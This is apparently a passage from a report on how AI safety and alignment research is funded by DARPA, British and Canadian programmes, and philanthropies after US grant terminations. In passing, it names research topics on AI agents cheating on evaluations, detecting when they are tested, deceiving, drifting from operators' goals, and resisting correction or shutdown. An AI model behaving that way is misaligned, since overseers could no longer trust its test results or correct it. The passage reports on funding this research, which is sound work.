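| Maximum length | Three or four years | 12 months |
| Expected awards | About nine a year | Several a year |
| Who could apply | Universities and nonprofit research organisations | US universities and military academies |
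| Defending AI against attackers | Excluded | One of three main subjects |

DARPA's public documents do not include a total budget for AI Forge. Ten awards a year at the first-cycle cap would cost $15 million, while NSF planned to spend about $10 million a year on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. AI Forge could therefore match or exceed the old programme's annual spending, but it would fall far short of replacing the hundreds of computer science awards that NSF did not make in 2026.

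Universities can spend the money on salaries, student stipends, tuition, travel and overhead, which make up most of what a laboratory needs. Computing does not count towards the cap, and the programme promises access to large models and processors that universities can rarely afford. This would help laboratories after a funding gap, when computing is otherwise hard to pay for.

The length of the award is a much bigger problem. A professor who takes on a doctoral student with an AI Forge award has to find another four years of support elsewhere. Under Tether, a DARPA project that passed its go/no-go reviews could continue. An AI Forge team can apply again, but only if its idea fits one of the challenges in the new cycle. The programme therefore suits a group that already has steady funding and wants to hire postdocs or engineers for a particular project. It is much less useful to a group that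 has lost its main grant and needs to keep its staff.

### Publication, ownership and foreign students

AI Forge allows more openness than the DARPA contracts that caused disputes in the early 2000s. Applicants must propose fundamental research, the government's term for work whose results researchers ordinarily publish. DARPA also wants teams to release what they produce under a permissive open-source licence, which lets anyone use and change it.

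These rules could tighten. The first cycle required neither classified research nor security clearances, but DARPA's request in June asked universities whether they could do classified research, and Marge's slides list security clearances as part of what the forum involves. After 2001, DARPA's computer security research became more secret, and universities lost most of their share of it.

The rules on nationality are stricter than those on publication. Only American citizens and permanent residents can lead or co-lead a project. Other foreign researchers can take part, including as technical leads, but the university must submit a written justification for each, along with a DARPA form and two identity documents. Permanent residents need the same paperwork. Foreign researchers also need approval before joining the pitch phase.

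This is less restrictive than the DARPA grants that barred professors from employing foreign students altogether. But most new computer science doctoral students come from abroad, and a professor with 12 months to finish a project might choose an American to avoid a delay. The published rules don't cover what happens if DARPA rejects someone the project depends on.

### Progress by late November

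In late August the forum's website showed no open challenges, active projects or published results. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* later listed the first cycle as closed. The council may have chosen teams without announcing them, since Riverside Research still has to agree on a contract with each university.

By late November the website had a new agenda for the second cycle, but it still listed October 23 as the release date for a schedule, more than a month late. A delay of a few weeks is minor for a new programme, but a researcher whose grant NSF terminated in April 2025 had by then waited 19 months, far longer than most laboratories can keep their staff without pay.

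The second agenda has nine challenges instead of 15. According to GovSignals, it adds a fourth subject, assurance, which means gathering enough evidence to justify trusting a system for a particular job. It also has a new challenge on controlling AI systems that carry out research and experiments by themselves. Tracing the origins of an AI system's data and components had its own challenge in June but no longer does.

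DARPA plans to revise the challenges every six months because the field moves so fast, which helps it avoid paying for outdated work. However, a professor has to choose a student's thesis topic years before the student finishes, and may avoid one that DARPA could drop from the agenda in six months.

### From "safety" to "security"

None of the first 15 challenge titles contains the word "safety" or "alignment". The government had been dropping the language of safety for a year. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research on commercial AI.

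Some people outside government thought the new name mattered little. In an advocacy group's statement, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". That same month, in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, Kraprayoon (2025) proposed federal research on evaluating unexpected AI behaviour, a familiar safety topic, as a way to promote the use of American technology.

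NIST's centre changed its name again in autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence". It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NSF's *Super Intelligence* describes the agency as a major funder of "SI research", and Dinner (2026) reports in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* that NASA was hurrying to change its communications and computer systems to comply. Some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate, Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. The term also makes grants harder to track, because safety researchers have long used "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, while in a federal database it may soon refer to any machine learning.

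The centre was renamed in 2026, but its mandate seems largely unchanged. The duties SSTI listed in 2025 closely match those in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre tests models for "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, and looks for hidden vulnerabilities in foreign models. It also opposes foreign regulation that it considers burdensome for American companies.

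The centre's recent work is still recognisably safety research. NIST lists draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people do harm, advice on preparing for incidents during training and testing, and a joint project with the UK AI Security Institute. Its research blog has also covered AI agents that cheat on evaluations. MacKenzie's view that the mission survived therefore looks largely right for evaluation research inside government.

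The benefit to universities is less clear. The mandate provides for voluntary agreements with private developers and evaluators, but does not mention academic researchers. University groups can use the centre's guidance and comment on its drafts, but neither provides money for student stipends.

### Which questions fit

Much alignment research fits a military programme well because officers also want AI systems to follow instructions. DARPA defines AI control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent", which is very close to the usual definition of alignment. The 15 challenges include training that gives a model the wrong goal, agents whose goals drift from their operator's, and judging AI systems that know more than their human supervisors.

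Evaluation research also fits, because DARPA wants tests that predict how an AI agent will perform in real use, including when the agent can detect that it is being tested. DARPA also wants to probe agents for deception and estimate the risk of rare but catastrophic failures. NSF's earlier programme funded little of this. Few academics study deception and control, so a handful of awards could make a noticeable difference.

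The AI Forge challenges include few tests for dangerous abilities. They focus on whether a system is dependable for its operators, while CAISSI studies whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A university group that specialises in the second question would have to adapt its work considerably to win an AI Forge award.

The programme also takes the operator's intentions as given. None of its 15 challenges covers what a model should do when its users disagree, or when an instruction is harmful or illegal. An alignment researcher might study these questions, which matter at least as much in war as in civilian life. The challenges also do not cover bias, misinformation or the effects of chatbots on their users, so this defense money does not replace the grants that NSF terminated on some of these subjects.

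DARPA has also settled some questions about risk in advance. Its challenge on continual learning, in which a system keeps learning from new data while in use, "takes the position that the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks". A researcher could win funding to make such systems more secure, but probably not to investigate whether the military should avoid them. The challenges on testing leave more room for unwelcome findings because they are meant to give officials reliable evidence before they approve a system.

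Some academics may refuse the money because better control could make AI weapons easier to use. DARPA's report begins with AI entering "warfighting functions", so they would be right to see a military purpose in it. The open-source rule would let hospitals and civilian developers use the same methods, but it does not remove the objection.

Independence from companies is a separate concern. AI companies helped write the challenges and advise the forum. DARPA tells them that AI Forge will let them "leverage the brainpower" of university researchers and help shape how the government verifies AI systems. It also hopes that successful projects will persuade companies to invest in the same research. Companies could become new sponsors for university groups when the groups' 12 months end, but they could also offer jobs to the groups' students.

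### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department runs a much larger AI programme, the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery with AI. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports $159 million for 12 projects in October, an average of about $13 million each. The mission supported 297 projects in its first year.

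Universities lead several of the October projects. The University of California, San Diego is expanding a database of RNA structures, MIT is speeding up calculations in particle physics, and Harvard is working on quantum computing. Harvard won its award while the government was still in court trying to reinstate its earlier cuts to the university's funding, so the dispute had not shut Harvard out of every new federal programme.

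An AI safety group would struggle to use this money for its own research. The projects need people who can build AI tools for chemistry, physics or biology, and a machine-learning student whose safety group had lost its grant could easily move to one. But the Genesis Mission will also produce scientific results that may be hard for people to check. One of AI Forge's challenges is to verify results from AI systems that know more than human experts, and in the first cycle each team had at most $1.5 million and a year to work on it.

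## State funding for AI safety research in Britain and Canada

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced grants for 60 alignment projects in eight countries, at least four of them at American universities. The programme, the Alignment Project, had about £27 million (roughly $36 million), more than NSF had planned to spend on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Canada's smaller programme funds research on subjects including misinformation and political persuasion. The two programmes have funded some of the work that American agencies stopped supporting. But their grants are short-term, and AISI backed away from a second round it had promised for summer 2026.

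### The Alignment Project

AISI, a government body that tests advanced AI models and does its own safety research, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and foundations. This was already a large sum for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of such work, gave around $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects the year before.

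New partners brought the total to £27 million by February. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million, about a fifth. Microsoft joined at the same time, and Anthropic and Amazon Web Services had been partners from the start. The public partners include the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes and two British research funders. Most of the other partners are philanthropies and investment funds, such as Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures. The institute's announcements do not break down the rest of the money, so it is unclear how much comes from the British government.

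More than 800 teams from 466 institutions in 42 countries applied. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, a success rate of about 7%. NSF expected the same rate for its applicants under the budget the White House proposed for 2027.

The programme covers research on how to stop an AI system from doing dangerous things even when it tries to, and how to build systems that do not try. AISI wanted people from outside the field to work on these questions, and several of the American projects involve such people. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, economists who study incentives and information, are looking at "memory design", among other things. Developers can make an AI system forget what it has learned, which may let them shape its behaviour in ways that would not work on people.

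Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution. With current methods, developers find it hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will produce. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more projects at the university. Benjamin Van Roy will build a mathematical model of how training could produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk, and John Duchi leads a study of what data AI agents need in order to reflect people's honest preferences.

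Announcements from AISI, Stanford and Canada's research programme describe at least eight university projects, four American and four Canadian. Three of the American projects are at Stanford, which was not on AI Forge's list of members in August 2026.

### What a grant pays for

American laboratories could apply to the Alignment Project without moving or finding a British partner. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) counts any institution that can receive NSF or NIH money as an academic institution. Grants normally range from £50,000 to £1 million and cover all eligible costs, including salaries and overhead that directly supports the project. Amazon also provides computing, which would help groups that can no longer afford to rent processors.

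The programme was fairly quick. Applications closed on September 10, 2025, and AISI planned to tell the winners in November. The public announcement came five months after the deadline, compared with eight months for one award from NSF's safety programme.

The grants are too short to train a doctoral student. AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly and six to 24 months for the rest. It did not strictly enforce the shorter limit. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany, won two years of British government money for five full-time researchers to study whether models can detect when they are being tested. AISI will pay doctoral students for work on a project but not for a whole doctorate, and it excludes training costs and equipment meant mainly for use after the project ends.

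AISI's funding is also less useful in an emergency because AISI pays universities monthly in arrears, after they report on milestones. A university whose federal grants have just stopped has to pay salaries from other funds first. AISI will consider one advance payment in exceptional cases.

Researchers own what they produce, but the AI Security Institute (AISI) decides any limits on publication case by case, depending on the funder. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each funder may also score proposals by its own criteria. This could matter for evaluation research, because two of the funders, OpenAI and Anthropic, make models that a university group might want to test. AISI's role as intermediary gives researchers some protection. The AISI staff who help applicants improve their proposals do not sit on the panel that assesses them.

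### British funding also swings

When the AI Security Institute (AISI) announced the first winners, it invited researchers to apply for another round that summer. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* also announced this round. By August 2026, AISI's *The Alignment Project* instead said the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", without giving a reason.

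AISI had told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals and reapply. The 41 shortlisted teams that won no funding had probably put the most work into their proposals, since they had spent weeks developing full applications with AISI's researchers. Some may have turned down other opportunities while they waited.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) expects to run other academic grant programmes and has run smaller ones before. AISI's *Grants* lists 20 projects on systemic safety, meaning the risks of using AI throughout the economy and public services. Universities such as Leeds and King's College London won some of these grants, for subjects including how groups of AI agents cooperate. In March 2025 AISI opened a £5 million Challenge Fund for research on misuse, safeguards and the protection of critical systems. Grants were worth up to £200,000, and researchers outside Britain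 could apply. The UK government presented the fund as part of the institute's "renewed security focus".

British spending on computing has swung much further. In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved about £1.3 billion of computing projects that its Conservative predecessor had announced, including a supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh, which had suffered most from the Lighthill report. Ministers said the previous government had promised the money without budgeting for it. In June 2025 they revived the Edinburgh project with up to £750 million.

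The main harm was delay and uncertainty, since nobody lost a machine they were already using. Safety researchers would have had only a share of the supercomputer's time, because such machines serve many sciences. As in the American cases, a change of government upset researchers' plans even though few people objected to the research itself. But the cancellation was easier to reverse than a mass termination of grants, because a government can reorder a computer ten months later more easily than it can reassemble a research team.

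Britain has since announced more money for AI research in general. *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* (Saran, 2026) reports on new support for laboratories at Oxford and University College London. In October 2026 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which funds much of the country's university research, named 20 Turing AI Fellows, whose subjects range from personalised medicine to clean energy and nuclear safety. As with the American "AI for science" money, an AI safety group can benefit only if its work fits the funded subjects.

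### Canada's programme

In April 2024, Canada promised C$50 million for AI safety, and that November it launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute. CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024) describes two streams of research. In one, the National Research Council works on government priorities such as cybersecurity and national security. In the other, CIFAR, a research charity supported by governments and private donors, received C$27 million to run an independent programme.

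CIFAR's first AI safety grants were ten small, one-year awards of C$100,000, each supporting up to two postdocs (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). One went to a project led by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, on the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions (CKPG Today, 2025, *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*). By the end of 2025, CIFAR had awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*).

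CIFAR then put C$1 million into the Alignment Project to support four projects at the universities of Toronto and Alberta. Each receives C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Funding all four for two years at that rate would cost C$1.32 million, more than CIFAR has committed. In one of the projects, Bei Jiang at Alberta plans to estimate the probability of very rare model failures, using statistical methods that other fields already use for rare events. Ordinary tests may never catch these failures, yet they could happen often once millions of people use the model.

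The programme's other work is closer to social science. *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) reports that its directors initially chose to focus on known and emerging risks rather than the possibility that AI could threaten humanity's survival. *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) describes eight projects from March 2026. Researchers at Toronto will test whether repeated conversations with the same chatbot change voters' views more than a single one. In another project, Toronto researchers will study when a chatbot's artificial empathy leads people to trust bad medical advice.

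A third project, led from Montreal, studies how AI can correct false beliefs among English and French speakers. Its seven members include Gordon Pennycook and David Rand of Cornell University in New York State. NSF began cancelling misinformation grants in April 2025, so Canada is now funding the kind of research that the United States stopped funding. But the eight projects share just over C$1 million, perhaps C$130,000 each on average. A grant that size might pay for some experiments and a postdoc, but it would not keep an American laboratory open.

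By March 2026, CIFAR had announced about C$4.4 million in awards, roughly a sixth of its C$27 million. The slow start disadvantages anyone who lost a grant in 2025 but leaves most of the money for later rounds.

Canada has since made much larger commitments. *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026) reports over C$200 million for the country's three national AI institutes and its safety institute. In September 2026 the AI minister, Evan Solomon, pointed to a C$150 million investment in Bengio's efforts to build safer AI (Global News, *Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety, minister says*). That investment is more than five times the budget of CIFAR's programme. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to develop safer AI, has also won a grant from the Alignment Project. If most of the C$150 million goes to LawZero, Canada will gain safety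 researchers, but some of them may come from its own universities.

### Comparison with the American losses

The Alignment Project is worth nearly as much as the computer science grants that NSF terminated:

| | Projects | Value in US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| NSF computer science grants terminated, by Grant Witness's count | 85 | $44.6 million |
| Shortfall in new NSF computer science awards, by July 2026 | 364 | Not known |
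| Alignment Project, first round | 60 | About $36 million |
| CIFAR's safety programme, to March 2026 | 24 | About $3 million |

The last two rows overlap because both include CIFAR's four alignment projects. The NSF figures cover all of computer science, and only a small part of that money would have gone to safety. Even NSF's safety programme had mostly funded work on robots, vehicles and similar systems. For alignment research alone, the British programme therefore compares better with NSF funding than the table suggests.

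American universities get only part of the British money, however. The average Alignment Project grant is about £450,000. If each of the four known American projects received that much, the total would be about $2.4 million, 5% of what computer scientists lost in the terminations. More of the 60 projects may be at American universities, but even 20 average grants would total only $12 million.

Britain and Canada have done more to keep alignment research going worldwide than to help particular American groups that lost federal grants. The Alignment Project chose the best proposals it could find, and its criteria did not include whether a group had recently lost such a grant.

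### Whether researchers have moved

In a poll that Nature published in March 2025, about three-quarters of the American scientists who replied were considering leaving the country. Considering a move is easier than making one, which may mean finding a job for a partner, getting a visa and accepting a lower salary.

In August 2026, the Tri-agency Institutional Programs Secretariat's *Government of Canada announces results for Intake 1* (2026) announced more than C$541 million to attract leading researchers from abroad, over 100 times what CIFAR had by then awarded for AI safety. The amount suggests that Canada is eager to recruit these researchers, but they could come from any country and work in almost any field.

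There is less evidence that researchers have actually left the United States, and there is no reliable count of AI safety researchers who have done so since 2025. Some American universities have reported losing faculty to Europe. Most of the biomedical trainees who had to leave American jobs because of late NIH renewals went abroad, but AI researchers have better-paid alternatives at home.

A count of departures would also miss people who never came to the United States. Some foreign students who have stopped applying to American doctoral programmes may have gone to Toronto or Oxford instead.

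The Alignment Project does little to encourage researchers to move abroad. It funds them where they already work, through agreements with their universities, so a Stanford professor who took a job in Toronto halfway through a project would lose the grant.

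## Philanthropic money as a replacement

Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026, nearly ten times the budget of Britain's Alignment Project. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, more than the $655 million the White House wants NSF to spend on all AI research in 2027. Donors are too small to replace the federal government in most sciences, but in AI safety they may already outspend it. However, much of their money goes to organisations outside universities, and it rarely covers the full cost of research on a campus. It can also disappear suddenly, as it did in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and the field lost one of its largest donors.

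### What foundations can cover

Foundations and other nonprofits paid for about 15% of basic and applied research at American universities and nonprofit research organisations in 2023, or roughly $17 billion of nearly $115 billion, according to Physics Today's *Philanthropies selectively mitigate damage from lost federal science funding* (2026). France Córdova, a former NSF director who now runs the Science Philanthropy Alliance, wrote in Stanford Social Innovation Review that the cuts Trump proposed for 2026 would have taken $30.5 billion from four science agencies, while philanthropy gave science an estimated $16.7 billion in 2022. Donors would have needed to almost triple their giving to replace that money, but Congress passed a nearly flat budget instead.

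Harvey Fineberg, the retired president of the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, says philanthropies can "fill gaps, not gulfs". In 2025 the foundation set aside $55 million for some 400 postdocs, or about $137,000 each. The University of Washington received $2.5 million, enough to support 16 postdocs for nine months to two years. Judging by the NIH evidence on late renewals, this is a sensible way to protect research capacity with a limited sum, because it pays the people most likely to leave and lasts longer than many funding gaps.

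Few of these rescue programmes seem designed for AI safety researchers. The Simons Foundation is spending $45 million to help New York institutions hire 55 junior faculty despite hiring freezes, but only in mathematics, physics, neuroscience, and ecology and evolution. Some smaller foundations are concentrating on subjects the administration has targeted, such as climate change. The Research Corporation for Science Advancement divided $800,000 among 11 scientists whose funding had stopped or was late. Andrew Feig, who works there, lists AI among the subjects the administration still wants to support. A foundation might therefore assume that a computer scientist has other sources of funding, even if NSF has just terminated their grant on misinformation.

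### The donors who fund AI safety

AI safety has its own donors, which are very large for such a small field. Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, collects their funding figures up to November 1, 2026 in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Many of the totals are estimates, and some money appears twice because donors give to each other.

| Donor | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Size of grants |
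|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | $12,000 to $160 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Not published |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | About $550,000 on average in the main 2026 round |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Up to $1 million in recent calls |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2 million | Closed in August | Typically $10,000 to $150,000 |

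Coefficient's $409 million is the sum of two of its funds, one of which also covers other catastrophic risks. Coefficient's own total for technical AI safety, security and training people for the field was $351 million in 2025, up from $168 million in 2024. Transformer estimates that Coefficient gave only about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight in 2024, but it uses a far narrower definition. A headline total for "AI safety" is therefore a poor guide to how much funding a university alignment group could hope to win.

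Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, focuses on academic research. It gave just over $10 million to 27 AI safety projects in 2025, an average of about $370,000. Ohio State's *Event Recap* mentions two of its awards there: $500,000 to three professors for AI safety research and $92,364 to another for work on how models behave in use. A 2026 call for proposals on multi-agent safety, run with Google DeepMind and others, offered up to $1 million over one or two years.

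The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and gives most of it to work on catastrophic AI risk. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* classified 89 organisations using the descriptions on their websites and estimated AI's share of the recommended funding at 86%. In 2026 Dustin Moskovitz joined as a second funder, and the main round nearly doubled, to $63 million across 115 grants.

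The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the biggest new donor of 2026. In June it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as model safety. By November it had not published a list of those grants, and researchers had no way to apply.

### How much reaches universities

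Most of these donors do not seem to publish the share of their funding that goes to universities, but their grant lists give a rough idea. A list of 25 grants from late 2024 and 2025 in Open Philanthropy's database totals $27.9 million, excluding one with no published amount. Universities are the named recipients of seven of the 25, and the six of those with published amounts total $11.4 million, or 41% of the money.

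Most of that money went to policy and economics rather than technical safety research. Oxford's AI Governance Initiative received $5.4 million, and an MIT project on AI trends and their effects received $3.6 million. The other four grants, to Berkeley, Illinois and the University of Texas at Austin, came to $2.4 million, or less than 9% of the total. They funded projects including secure methods of auditing AI systems and a training camp on red-teaming.

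Counting by named recipient also misses some university money. Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at Illinois, received $680,000 for research on AI benchmarks, and the database lists it under his name. A nonprofit got $59,400 for a Berkeley laboratory. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, has $12 million from Open Philanthropy to pass on to academics and independent researchers. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* describes one such grant, to Nicholas Tomlin at Berkeley, for explaining the decisions of systems that play chess and Go better than any human.

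The 25 grants add up to less than a tenth of what Coefficient committed in 2025, and its biggest grants since then have mostly gone to organisations outside universities. In 2026 it approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy models. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is getting $68 million over three years. Universities' share of Coefficient's funding has probably fallen, though the amount they receive may have risen.

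The same donor has funded individual professors generously. In 2025 Jacob Steinhardt's Berkeley laboratory won nearly $2.6 million over three years to buy computing, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* (2025). Few NSF grants would pay for that much computing. CHAI, the Berkeley alignment group, received a longer commitment of $11,955,246 over five years from Open Philanthropy. More ordinary grants are much smaller. University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) reports that the two Canadian professors got $412,500 over two years to make AI agents more reliable. Split between two campuses, the grant provides about $103,000 a year for each.

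Academics had an unusually good opportunity in 2025, when Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) planned to spend about $40 million in five months through an open call for technical research. That was twice the planned budget of NSF's whole safety programme. By November 2026, Coefficient's open calls were for training, events and starting new organisations. It finds most of its other grants through its own research, which helps professors its staff already know.

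Staff time may explain part of the preference for large organisations. Coefficient says staff time is the main limit on its work, and according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a new employee would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. The employee would need to approve more than 70 projects the size of the Canadian one to direct that much.

Donors can weaken universities while strengthening the field. Coefficient encourages its grantees to raise salaries to compete for talent, and a professor on a federal grant cannot match those salaries. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that Coefficient supports, offers up to $200,000 to people who want to move into safety work full-time. A postdoc whose NSF grant has ended could use this money to continue the same research, but perhaps at a nonprofit, where there may be no doctoral students to train.

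### What $1 million of research costs

A foundation grant usually brings a university much less overhead than a federal one. Large research universities negotiate federal rates that are often around 55% of direct costs, while many foundations pay 10% to 15%. For a project with $1 million in direct costs, the simplest calculation is:

| Overhead rate | Direct costs | Overhead | Total paid to the university |
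|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | $1,000,000 | $550,000 | $1,550,000 |
| 15% | $1,000,000 | $150,000 | $1,150,000 |
| 10% | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $1,100,000 |

The professor has $1 million to spend either way, but the university receives $400,000 to $450,000 less for buildings and administration when the money comes from a foundation.

The gap in overhead funding is often smaller, because the federal overhead rate does not apply to tuition, major equipment and some other costs. If those made up $250,000 of a grant's $1 million in direct costs, the government would pay 55% of the remaining $750,000, or $412,500. A foundation that paid 15% of the full $1 million would give the university $262,500 less. Some foundations also let researchers charge rent or administrative help as direct costs, which narrows the gap further.

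Low overhead makes good sense for donors. A $1 million grant, including overhead, buys about $645,000 of direct research at a 55% rate and $909,000 at 10%. But the building costs the same whoever pays for the project. The hypothetical laboratory that lost its $1.2 million grant had $220,000 a year in direct costs and $80,000 in overhead. A foundation paying 10% would add only $22,000 for overhead, so the university would have to find another $58,000 a year, more than the cost of one of the four students. A university can cover that gap for a few laboratories while most of its research has federal funding, but doing so is much harder when many laboratories switch to donors at once.

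The Trump administration cited foundations' low overhead rates to argue that the government should pay less too. NIH announced a 15% cap on overhead in February 2025, and the Energy Department, NSF and the Defense Department followed. Under the cap, a federal grant for the $1 million project would have paid no more than a foundation grant. Universities replied that foundations could pay so little only because the government paid more. Federal judges blocked the caps, and an appeals court upheld the NIH ruling in January 2026. The law in that case was fairly clear, since Congress had for years forbidden NIH to change how it pays overhead.

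### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, and some of his colleagues started the FTX Future Fund in February 2022. It planned to give at least $100 million that year to projects meant to improve humanity's long-term future, with AI safety among its main subjects. By the end of June it had made more than 250 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Its university grantees included Lionel Levine at Cornell and Anca Dragan at Berkeley, both for alignment research.

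On November 10, 2022, the staff of the FTX Future Fund resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Its customers had lost billions of dollars, and a jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud.

Grantees who had already been paid also risked having to return the money. In a bankruptcy, the people running the failed company try to recover money for its creditors. Federal law lets them reclaim some payments from the previous two years, and state laws can cover a longer period. Gifts are especially vulnerable because the company received nothing of equal value in return, and a charity may have to repay them even if it knew nothing of the fraud. For example, a laboratory that had received $400,000 of a promised $1 million would lose the other $600,000 and might also have to repay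 the $400,000, including whatever it had already paid to students. When NSF terminates a grant, by contrast, the university normally does not have to repay money it has properly spent.

Several recipients gave money back. Stanford said in 2023 that it would return about $5.5 million in FTX gifts, mostly for pandemic research. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruism organisations, agreed to repay nearly $27 million. A rich university can repay such a sum from its general funds, but a professor starting a laboratory can't. Some grantees left money they badly needed unspent until they knew whether they would have to return it.

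Within days, Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost FTX money, but it also paused many of its own new commitments because the field had far less money available. SFF pointed applicants to its Speculation Grants, which a group of trusted advisers can approve between regular rounds. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many university groups these donors rescued. They responded faster than NSF has for the researchers whose funding it cut in 2025, but the response depended on another very rich donor, whose wealth came from Facebook shares rather than cryptocurrency.

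### Fast money for unusual ideas

Donors most clearly outperform the government on speed. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved $10 million to help him set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. A typical Coefficient grant now needs approval from only one person besides the employee who investigated it. BlueDot decides on grants of up to $20,000 in five days on average. Successful NSF applicants can wait more than a year.

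Schmidt Sciences, the donor most useful to universities, has been slower. It closed its calls on trustworthy AI and interpretability in May 2026 and was due to choose the winners that summer, but had announced none by November 1. The head of its AI safety programme left for the OpenAI Foundation in July. SFF also had delays in 2026, and admitted that a confusing process had kept some recommended applicants from getting money. An academic who needs an answer before the next payroll would do better with a small, quick grant, which might cover a few months of a student's stipend.

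Donors can also back ideas that a review panel would find strange. In *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Alexander Berger (2026), Coefficient's chief executive, writes that he wants the organisation to remain willing to support topics that are neglected "(and sometimes weird)". In AI safety, it supported Redwood Research, which pioneered work on AI control, a subject DARPA later made one of the main topics of AI Forge. A small fund also gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants for research on corrigibility, meaning whether an AI system will let people correct it or shut it down.

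But foundations that fund a new idea may not keep funding it. Mark Raizen, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin who relies mostly on philanthropy, told Physics Today that "foundations don't fund continuously", because an idea is no longer risky once it is proven. He said federal agencies will renew a grant for good work. AI safety donors sometimes make long commitments, such as CHAI's five-year grant, and Coefficient renewed its support for CHAI once before. Other donors have been less dependable. The Long-Term Future Fund made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024, then only 20 in 2025, and closed in summer 2026. A successor fund opened with about $0.9 million. The Future of Life Institute paused its doctoral fellowships in autumn 2026 while it reconsidered them, and another foundation seems never to have carried out its plan to give $20 million a year to AI safety.

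### A handful of decision-makers

Coefficient supplied about 72% of what the listed donors gave in 2025, based on Manifund's estimates. If it had stopped, the others would have had to give more than three times as much as they did to replace it. Funding should depend less on Coefficient in 2026, when its share should be nearer 54% because the other donors together expect to give about $850 million. However, some of that $850 million comes from Coefficient's main funder. Moskovitz is paying for nearly half of SFF's main round, and Good Ventures, the foundation he started with his wife Cari Tuna, provided roughly four-fifths of the money that Coefficient directed across all its causes in 2025.

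Berger expects the AI boom to produce a surge of new philanthropy, and one of his colleagues writes of dozens of philanthropists hoping to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years. These donors would make the field less dependent on Moskovitz, but many of them would owe their wealth to AI. A fall in the value of AI companies could therefore reduce several donors' budgets at the same time, and probably the companies' own research grants too.

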